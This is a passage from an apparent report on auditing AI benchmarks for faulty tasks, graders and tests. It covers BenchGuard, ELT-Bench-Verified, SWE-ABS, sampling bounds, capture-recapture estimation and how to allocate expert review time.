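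The test still has weaknesses. Four of BenchGuard's six creators work at Phylo, and the team refined the fault categories in the tool's prompt by auditing these same two benchmarks, so the prompt may suit them unusually well. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* reports lower figures from a test on faults that benchmark creators had acknowledged when they updated their own work. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, identified the correct cause of 35 to 60% of the faults in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Giving credit for every faulty task that an auditor flagged, whatever the reason, would have overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points.

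The one BixBench issue that all five models missed was the meaning of "frequency ratio" in a question about bacterial strains. The experts clarified that it meant the proportion of strain 287. If a mixture contains three parts of strain 287 and one part of another strain, the ratio is 3, but the proportion is 0.75. If the reference program calculates a proportion and the grader expects one, the files are consistent, so to notice the problem a reviewer has to know that a biologist could reasonably read the phrase another way.

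Conventions of the field also explain the issues that the models matched only partly. One question asked for a "KEGG enrichment" analysis, which tests whether the genes affected in an experiment cluster in particular biological pathways. Biologists commonly do this in one of two ways. They either select a list of genes and check whether a pathway is over-represented in it, or rank all the genes and check where the pathway's genes fall. The two methods can give different answers, so the experts specified which to use. A model identified this exact issue only when the prompt also included a summary of how an agent had approached the question.

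Another partial match may not have been a fault. The experts had added an instruction to report a result as a decimal rather than a percentage, but the grading model already accepted both formats.

The experts had not listed one problem that all five models reported as serious. A question asked about "all significantly differentially expressed genes", meaning genes whose activity differed reliably between two groups of samples. The reference program removed two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis, but the question did not mention this. Removing samples can change which genes count as significant, so a sound analysis of all the data could produce a different answer and be marked wrong.

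It is less clear that the experts overlooked it. Phylo lists removing samples "based on unstated discretion" among the faults it found in BixBench, so its reviewers knew about this kind of problem. Phylo also deliberately left some gaps that it thought a competent expert could fill. If the two samples were obviously defective, reviewers might have expected any good analyst to remove them. Tu and colleagues call the finding a "strong possible" inconsistency, and nobody has confirmed it. An analyst who had not seen the reference program could help settle the matter by examining the data and deciding which samples to keep.

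### Solution fixation and the curse of knowledge

Tu and colleagues explain such omissions with two ideas from psychology. Solution fixation is the tendency to stay close to a solution one has already seen. In a 1991 study, David Jansson and Steven Smith found that designers who were shown an example copied its features, including its flaws. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when judging what others will understand. Someone who has removed two bad samples from a dataset may therefore write a question about "the data" without noticing that a reader would include those samples.

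The omissions in BixBench fit this explanation, since 21 of the 24 issues concerned missing information. That proportion may be slightly inflated, because BenchGuard's rules assign a fault to the instruction whenever it could also belong to the reference program. A wrong file name in ScienceAgentBench, though, could simply be a slip, so neither idea seems necessary to explain it. If the experts never saw the grading script, that could also explain more simply why they missed the SMILES fault.

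Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first drafts of BixBench's questions after reading a complete analysis, and it left out details, much as GPT-4o left hidden preconditions out of E2EDev's requirements. This suggests that working backwards from a finished solution encourages omissions, whether a person or a model does it. Fixation may also have affected the analysts who approved the questions, but neither benchmark was designed to measure it. A simple experiment could test for it by giving some reviewers only the instruction and others the instruction with the reference program, then counting the omissions each group noticed. If fixation is the cause, the first group should notice more.

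Models can be misled in a related way. In *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, GPT-5.4 became more likely to attribute a failure to its own code rather than the benchmark when it could use the benchmark's grading system. This tended not to happen with Gemini. BenchGuard avoids the problem by asking the model to examine a task it has not tried to solve.

### Sorting 383 findings

Auditing 50 BixBench questions with all five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. The audit produced 383 findings, nearly eight per question, but many were duplicates because different models often reported the same problem.

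Of these findings, 272 matched none of the experts' corrections, even partly. Tu and colleagues sorted them as follows:

| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints about grading with no demonstrated effect on scores | 112 |
| Objections to defensible scientific choices | 48 |
| Requests for information that the agent already receives | 44 |
| Valid clarifications that would not affect scores | 44 |
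| Strong possible contradictions | 24 |

The last 24 findings concerned only five questions, including the one with the missing samples. In another, the grader removed the minus sign from an answer before checking it. A third asked about jackdaws, but the expected answer seemed to be for zebra finches. The experts had missed these mistakes or left them in, though they are easy to confirm once someone points them out. The 383 findings yielded at most 28 distinct problems, including the 23 expert issues that the models had at least partly identified.

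Tu and colleagues sorted the unmatched findings in less than an hour, an average of about 13 seconds each. That is enough time to dismiss a generic complaint but not to decide whether a statistical method is defensible. They report that they could dismiss most findings at a glance and spent most of the time on a few difficult ones. A less experienced reviewer would probably need longer, or might dismiss a real fault.

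BenchGuard labels a finding "Confirmed" if the model gives it at least an 80% chance of being real, although nobody has confirmed it. Tu and colleagues warn that these confidence scores are not calibrated, so findings with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily correct about nine times in ten. A reviewer therefore can't safely read only the highest-scoring findings.

Keeping only the findings that several models share shortens the list but loses real faults. Of the 24 expert issues, 20 were exactly matched by at least one model, 15 by at least two, and 11 by at least three. Requiring three models to agree would therefore lose 9 of the 20 correct matches.

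Running code can settle some findings without an expert. Where possible, *Veritas* turns an agent's suspicion about a grader into a concrete solution and runs it against the real grader. This confirmed at least one fault in 27 of 82 tasks from the ALE benchmark. For the drug task, a builder could submit the correct drugs as SMILES strings to confirm that the grader rejects them. For the missing samples, the builder could repeat the analysis with all the data and see whether the answer changes, but someone would still have to decide whether the question should have mentioned that samples were removed.

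### ELT-Bench-Verified: a model's diagnosis and a human check

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) combines models and people more thoroughly. ELT-Bench tests whether agents can build "extract, load, transform" pipelines, which copy a company's data into a central warehouse and reshape it into useful tables. Its 100 tasks require 203 tables, and a table passes only if all its columns match the expected values. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 46 tables that passed (22.7%).

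The researchers examined 660 columns that had failed. For each one, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a database query that would reproduce the expected values exactly, and ran its queries to check them. It succeeded for 630. Comparing the successful query with the task description showed whether the first agent had made a mistake or the benchmark had relied on an unstated choice.

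A data engineer read all the reports and attributed 442 of the failures to the agent and 218 (33%) to the benchmark. In 156 of the 218, the grader rejected an equivalent answer. For example, one task asked for the growth "rate" of each country's economy. The agent gave Aruba's as 0.0441, but the expected value was 4.41, the same number as a percentage. Another 32 columns had ambiguous descriptions, and the last 30 had expected values that no reasonable query could produce. One of these 30 columns was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user" of a website, but it marked posts by two users who each had a reputation score of 995, although other users had scores above 87,000.

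The engineer did not need to correct the central diagnosis in any report. Three other people classified a sample of 50 columns and largely agreed on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85). But they too worked from the model's reports, which may have raised their agreement.

Zanoli and colleagues therefore also ran checks in which people could not see the model's conclusions. They changed the grader to accept equivalent formats, then asked three engineers to compare expected and submitted values without knowing whether either grader had accepted them. The sample included 20 columns that the old grader had rejected and the new one accepted, and the majority of engineers agreed with the new grader on all 20. Of 15 columns that both graders had rejected, the engineers considered 7 equivalent. The paper's account of those 15 is not entirely consistent, but some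 false rejections probably remain.

The model had proposed new expected values for the 30 impossible columns. To check these, three engineers wrote their own queries from the task descriptions and source data, without seeing the old values or the model's proposals. On average, two engineers agreed on only 57.8% of the columns, and an engineer's values matched the model's on 36.7%. The model was right that the old values were wrong, but its replacements were only one interpretation among several. Zanoli and colleagues therefore removed the columns instead of accepting the new values. Without this check, the benchmark would have gained 30 new labels that looked verified but that competent engineers would often have contradicted.

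The corrections raised the agent's score considerably:

| Version of the benchmark | Correct tables out of 203 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 22.7% |
| With the corrected grader only | 61 | 30.0% |
| With the 30 columns removed only | 50 | 24.6% |
| With both changes | 66 | 32.5% |

The score of a second agent, which used the same model but a different framework, rose from 20.2% to 32.5%. The increase was much larger than in ScienceAgentBench, partly because a single wrongly rejected column makes a whole table fail. Zanoli and colleagues left the 32 ambiguous descriptions unchanged because they think agents should be able to handle unclear requests. A stricter reviewer would call those columns underspecified, and fixing their descriptions might raise the scores further.

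In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent to audit a large collection of benchmarks and found critical faults in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These increases don't prove that the audit was right, because removing tasks that are merely hard would also raise the average. The team also checked the agent's accuracy with expert reviews and outside bug reports, which is stronger evidence.

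The audit of ELT-Bench examined only columns that had failed, so it could not find wrong values that the grader had accepted and could hardly have lowered the scores. Three engineers checked 15 accepted columns and found them all correct, but the sample was so small that up to 18% of accepted columns could still be wrong.

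## How much human review a benchmark needs

Some faults will remain in a benchmark after its builder has finished reviewing it. Whether its scores can be trusted depends on how many faults remain and which tasks they affect. Builders most often report the number of corrections they made, but readers can't infer either of these from that number.

### Corrections made and errors left

The correction rate is the share of drafted items that reviewers changed. Builders can take it from their records, as Liu and colleagues did for E2EDev (about 20% of requirements and nearly 50% of test cases). The residual error rate, the share of items still wrong after review, is harder to find because it counts what nobody noticed. If reviewers change only faulty items and repair them properly, both rates depend on the detection rate, which is the share of faults that the reviewers notice:

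correction rate = initial error rate × detection rate

residual error rate = initial error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The percentage of tests that reviewers correct isn't enough to tell how many faulty tests remain, because that also depends on the percentage of faults the reviewers notice. Suppose they correct 12 of 100 tests. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections of code and design documents found an average of 57% of the defects. At that rate, the draft contained about 21 faulty tests, and about nine remain. If the reviewers noticed 95% of faults, fewer than one would remain, and if they noticed 20%, 48 would.

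Real correction rates are even harder to interpret because they include edits that don't fix errors. For example, E2EDev's reviewers often made the wording clearer.

A builder can measure reviewers' detection rate by planting known faults among the drafts. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted faults, they probably notice about 75% of similar real ones. If they also find 30 real faults, the drafts probably contain about 40, so about ten remain. The planted faults have to be as subtle as the real ones, or the detection rate will look too high.

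### How wrong verdicts change a score

Let p be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, r the share of its correct programs that the tests reject, and a the share of its incorrect programs that they accept. Correct programs add p(1 − r) to the observed score and incorrect ones add (1 − p)a:

observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − r − a)

With r = 0.20 and a = 0.05, a model that truly solves 60% of the tasks scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50%, and one that solves 70% scores 57.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5 because the formula multiplies every difference in p by 1 − r − a, here 0.75. A perfect model would score 80%, and a model that solves nothing would score 5%.

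The order of the models stays the same as long as r and a are equal for all of them and add up to less than 1. But smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance. In this example, a builder who tested the two models on separate random sets of tasks would need nearly twice as many tasks to detect the difference with the same confidence.

Anyone applying the formula to published figures has to check what the percentages refer to. Studies of SWE-bench usually report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is not the same as a. For example, *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early agent running on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were incorrect but passed.

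For a strong model, these measures differ widely. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues' stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified cut the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. The stricter tests rejected its solutions to 37.8% of the tasks, including 16.6% that the original tests had accepted. If the new verdicts are right, about 21% of the solutions that originally passed were wrong (16.6 / 78.8), and the original tests had accepted about 44% of the agent's wrong solutions (16.6 / 37.8).

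Even that figure may be too low, since it counts only the errors the new tests caught. Yu and colleagues repeated the process on 50 tasks with two different models writing the tests. On average, GPT-5's tests lowered scores by 19.4 points, and those of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, lowered them by 15.9.

### Faults that belong to particular tasks

Most wrong verdicts come from particular tasks whose tests are consistently faulty, but the formula treats these errors as random.

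Suppose the tests for 20 of 100 tasks reject every correct program. No model can then score above 80% by writing correct programs, and averaging ten runs won't raise this ceiling. The ceiling matters most for strong models. Two models that solve 95% and 99% of the tasks would score about 76% and 79%, and any score above 80% would have to include passes on the faulty tasks.

Faulty tasks can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose ten of 100 tasks have tests that require a function name the task description doesn't give. Model A correctly solves 63 of the sound tasks and seven of the faulty ones, but those seven solutions fail the tests because they use different function names, so it scores 63. Model B correctly solves 60 sound tasks and six faulty ones. All its solutions pass because it uses the original names, which it memorized in training, so it scores 66 and ranks higher despite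 solving four fewer tasks.

The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard changed in a similar way, but because of weak tests. Under the stricter tests of *SWE-ABS*, the second-placed agent fell only from 77.4% to 65.4% and took first place, while the former leader dropped to fifth. The original tests had accepted about 35% of the new leader's wrong solutions and 44% of the old leader's. All 30 agents changed position, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order.

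Very few faults can change the rankings on a crowded leaderboard. Yu and colleagues also applied the added tests from *UTBoost* to the same 30 agents. These tests rejected only 105 of 11,041 passing solutions and lowered scores by an average of 0.7 points, but 24 agents changed position. Most of the moves must have been small, since the correlation was 0.98. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks, *UTBoost*'s added tests and corrected parser changed 18 of 44 positions.

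A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. The best agent in the study had solved only 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro's full public set. Stricter tests on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 points on the easier SWE-bench Verified.

Older research on image recognition gives less reason to worry about low error rates. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets. In ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they confirmed label errors in about 6% of the 50,000 images used for testing. Correcting or removing these labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models.

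The result was very different when Northcutt and colleagues graded the models only on the mislabelled images that had a clear correct label. NASNet-large fell from first place with the wrong labels to 29th with the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a much simpler model, rose from last to first. The more powerful models had apparently learned the dataset's typical mistakes, much as a coding model can learn the function names that an over-strict test requires.

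Northcutt and colleagues then calculated how two models would compare if such images were more common. At the images' actual share of 2.9%, the larger ResNet-50 beat ResNet-18 on the corrected labels, but at 9%, ResNet-18 came out ahead. A benchmark with a few faults can therefore still rank models correctly when their scores are far apart, but not necessarily when the scores are close or when some models have learned to pass the faulty tasks.

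### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate the residual error rate is to thoroughly check a random sample of finished items. If a share q of the items is faulty, the chance that all n sampled items are sound is about (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is roughly 3/n. An audit of 100 items that finds no faults therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the share of faulty items.

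If the audit does find faults, the bound rises:

| Items audited | No faults found | One fault found | Two faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

These bounds hold only if the auditors notice every fault in the sample. If they notice only 57%, the average for software inspections, the bound for a sample of 100 items with no faults found is about 5% instead of 3%. The sample also has to be spread across the benchmark, because a hundred tests from only ten websites could miss a problem that affects the other sites.

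A builder should audit complete requirements or tasks, including all their tests, if those are the units that earn a point. A low error rate per test can lead to a high error rate per unit. In E2EDev, for example, a model satisfies a requirement only if it passes all the tests for it. If 3% of the tests are faulty and the faults are independent, about 9% of requirements with three tests have at least one faulty test, as do about 37% of websites with 15 tests.

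The smaller the score differences a benchmark is meant to measure, the lower its residual error rate must be. If all the faults are over-strict tests, or all are weak tests, they can change the gap between two models by at most the share of faulty tasks. Faults in fewer than 10% of tasks therefore can't fully explain a 10-point gap, and an audit of 30 tasks that finds no faults is enough to show with 95% confidence that the share is below 10%. The top two agents on SWE-bench Verified were 1.4 points apart before the stricter tests. Showing that faults couldn't fully explain that gap would take an audit of about 215 tasks that finds no faults.

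At some point, adding tasks becomes more useful than checking the existing ones again. A score of 75% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, because another 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. Reducing the residual error rate from 1% to 0.5% would make little difference to that uncertainty.

### Two reviewers and the faults that both miss

Just as the overlap between an expert's and an agent's lists can show how many scenarios both missed, the overlap between two reviewers' findings can show how many faults remain. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and ten are the same:

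estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the reviewers have found 25 faults (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves an estimated five still to be found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose a benchmark has 20 obvious faults and 20 subtle ones, such as hidden preconditions, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing each obvious fault and a 10% chance of noticing each subtle one. Two reviewers would each find about 20 faults, with about 16 in common. The formula would estimate a total of about 24 faults, which implies that the reviewers had missed about one, when they had actually missed about 16.

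The large overlap between the two reviewers' findings comes from the obvious faults and gives almost no information about the subtle ones, so an estimate of missed faults based on it can be too low. If the reviewers discussed the items first, they would report more of the same faults and make this problem worse. The estimate can also be too high, for example if one reviewer concentrates on requirements and the other on test scripts, so that they rarely find the same fault.

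Studies of software inspection mostly found underestimates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections of requirements documents with a known number of defects. It compared the true totals with estimates from every possible team of two to six of each document's inspectors. The median estimate from a version of this formula was 45% too low with two inspectors and 34% too low with three. For a benchmark with 30 faults, a 45% underestimate would mean an estimate of 16 or 17.

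None of the methods Briand and colleagues tested was satisfactory with fewer than four reviewers. For four or more, they recommended the jackknife, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others. With four reviewers, its simplest form estimates the total as the number of faults found plus three quarters of the number that only one reviewer found. If the reviewers find 25 faults, eight of which only one of them noticed, the estimate is 25 + 0.75 × 8 = 31.

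Briand and colleagues tried to correct the two-person estimate by scaling it up, using the typical error on other documents. The median improved, but the variance of the estimates tripled. For individual documents, some corrected estimates were still far too low and others became far too high.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because software does not fully meet its assumptions. They found that a different correction, based partly on past experience, improved the estimates. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife but that there was little practical experience with these methods.

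Even an inaccurate estimate can help a builder decide whether to continue. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 situations with two inspectors, 1,000 times each, and judged each method partly by whether it led to the right decision about inspecting again. Douglas Chapman's variant did best. It adds one to each count before dividing and subtracts one at the end, which gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or 29.5, in the example above. It still underestimated badly when the inspectors found few defects in common, but it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

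The estimate of remaining faults tends to be too low, so a high estimate is a reason to keep reviewing, but a low one isn't enough reason to stop. Pairing a person with a language model might reduce the faults that both reviewers miss, since each has found faults that the other didn't. Nobody seems to have tested how accurate the estimate is for such pairs.

### Reviewers who agree and are wrong

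Reviewers can agree perfectly and still miss many errors. Suppose three reviewers compare 100 tests with the reference website. Ten tests contradict the website, and all three reviewers reject them. Another ten copy a rounding error from the website, like the one in the bill splitter, so all three approve them along with the 80 sound ones. Kappa is 1, but ten of the 90 approved tests (11%) are wrong. Ten more reviewers with the same instructions would probably approve them too, but a single reviewer who checked the arithmetic with a calculator would reject them.

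Northcutt and colleagues saw the same problem in image labels. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers chose the original label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. Even when all five agreed on a correction, it was sometimes wrong.

Experts later reviewed some of the same images, looking up unfamiliar categories and spending an average of 67 seconds on each image instead of five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images, almost the same as the crowdworkers' 42%, but the two groups disagreed about what the correct labels were. The crowdworkers accepted the algorithm's suggested label for 25% of the images, and the experts accepted it for only 18%. The experts more often rejected both labels, perhaps because they knew a better one.

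The same caution applies to agreement between people and an automatic grader. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 489 tasks in which agents set up a software project, fix an issue and write tests for the fix. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 grades the results by reading the code and running tests. Three professionals with programming experience checked 946 of its verdicts and agreed with more than 95% of them in each of the four types of task.

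The 946 verdicts, which are not a random sample, include 489 from complete runs, one for each task, and 457 from runs that covered only one stage of the work. In 371 of those 457, the agent and the conventional test scripts had disagreed. The annotators sided with the agent in 366 of these cases, with the scripts in two and with neither in three. This is strong evidence that the agent is usually right when the two disagree, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of either method across all verdicts.

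The other 86 cases were a random sample of those in which the agent and the scripts agreed, and the annotators confirmed 85. Guan and colleagues conclude that the risk of the agent and the scripts both being wrong is negligible, but one error in 86 is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.4%. The existing verdicts may also have influenced the annotators who were assessing them. A second researcher rechecked 48 cases blind and found one mistake. This check is useful, but with so few cases the annotators' error rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

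### Where to spend expert time

Checking verdicts by hand is slow. The annotators of *SWE-Cycle* averaged about one task an hour. At that rate, the 946 checks would take one person about 24 weeks of full-time work. A builder with less time should first use software to find the faults that don't require judgement.

Many faults can be found without an expert studying the tests. Guan and colleagues reran the official tests for 523 tasks from existing benchmarks and removed 34 whose tests no longer behaved as they should. They also categorised 3,267 disagreements between their grading agent and the evaluation scripts, and attributed about a third to breakdowns in the scripts' evaluation process. In several tasks from Apache Lucene, a search library, all 108 tests passed, but the program that read the results was written for a different format and recorded a score of zero.

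Experts should review every requirement, because the agents derive everything else from the requirements. In E2EDev, an error in one requirement can affect about three tests, which must be rewritten if the error is corrected later. Requirements are also short. If each takes ten minutes to review, one person can check all 244 in about 41 hours, while reading all 703 test scripts at 15 minutes each would take about 176 hours.

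At least one reviewer should read the requirement before seeing the reference solution, because a reviewer who already knows the solution may not notice what the requirement leaves out. The reference solution is more useful for judging finished programs. When Guan and colleagues hid the official solution from their grading agent, the average code score in complete runs rose by 18.4 points, apparently because the agent gave incomplete fixes too much credit.

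The next priority is to review a random sample of the scripts that pass on the reference solution. Reviewing only failing or suspicious items can miss most of the faults. In ImageNet, the estimate that 6% of labels were wrong was based on images the algorithm had flagged. When experts checked 1,000 unflagged images, they found errors in 16%, which raised the estimate for the whole dataset to about 20%. Flagged images were much more likely to be mislabeled, but 89% of images had no flag, so most of the errors were among those.

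The same could be true of the 445 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that passed OpenAI's filter and that its engineers never reviewed. Reviewing a random sample of 60 would give a first estimate of how many are faulty. If the sample contained no faults, the upper bound on the share of faulty tasks would be about 5%, at 95% confidence.

Experts should also review tasks that strong models repeatedly fail, where over-strict tests are most likely. The builder should repair the faults they find but report the fault rate for these tasks separately from the result of the random sample, because it is a poor guide to the rest of the benchmark.

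Some passing solutions are also worth reviewing. Wang and colleagues judged 22 passing solutions to SWE-bench tasks to be wrong, eight of them because they changed behaviour in ways the gold patch did not. A reviewer looking for weak tests could start with passing solutions that make such extra changes.

Tests that agents add also need human review. *SWE-ABS* strengthened tests for about $5 per improved task, but when the researchers checked the results for all 500 tasks by hand, they found that 53 had new tests that were too closely tied to the gold patch.

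For a benchmark the size of E2EDev, 100 hours of expert time might be divided like this:

| Work | Items | Minutes per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every requirement | 244 | 10 | 41 |
| Audit a random sample of passing scripts | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| Examine requirements that strong models repeatedly fail | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Have a second person independently review some requirements | 84 | 10 | 14 |

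The times are guesses, and a builder should replace them with measured times after a short trial. The builder should also adjust the plan to what the review finds. If the random sample contains eight scripts with empty steps, the builder should search all 703 for empty steps and repair them. After the repairs, the original sample no longer represents the benchmark, so the builder has to draw a new one to estimate the remaining error rate. If the builder repaired only the eight scripts and reported that the sample was now free of faults, about 8% of the unchecked scripts would still have empty steps.
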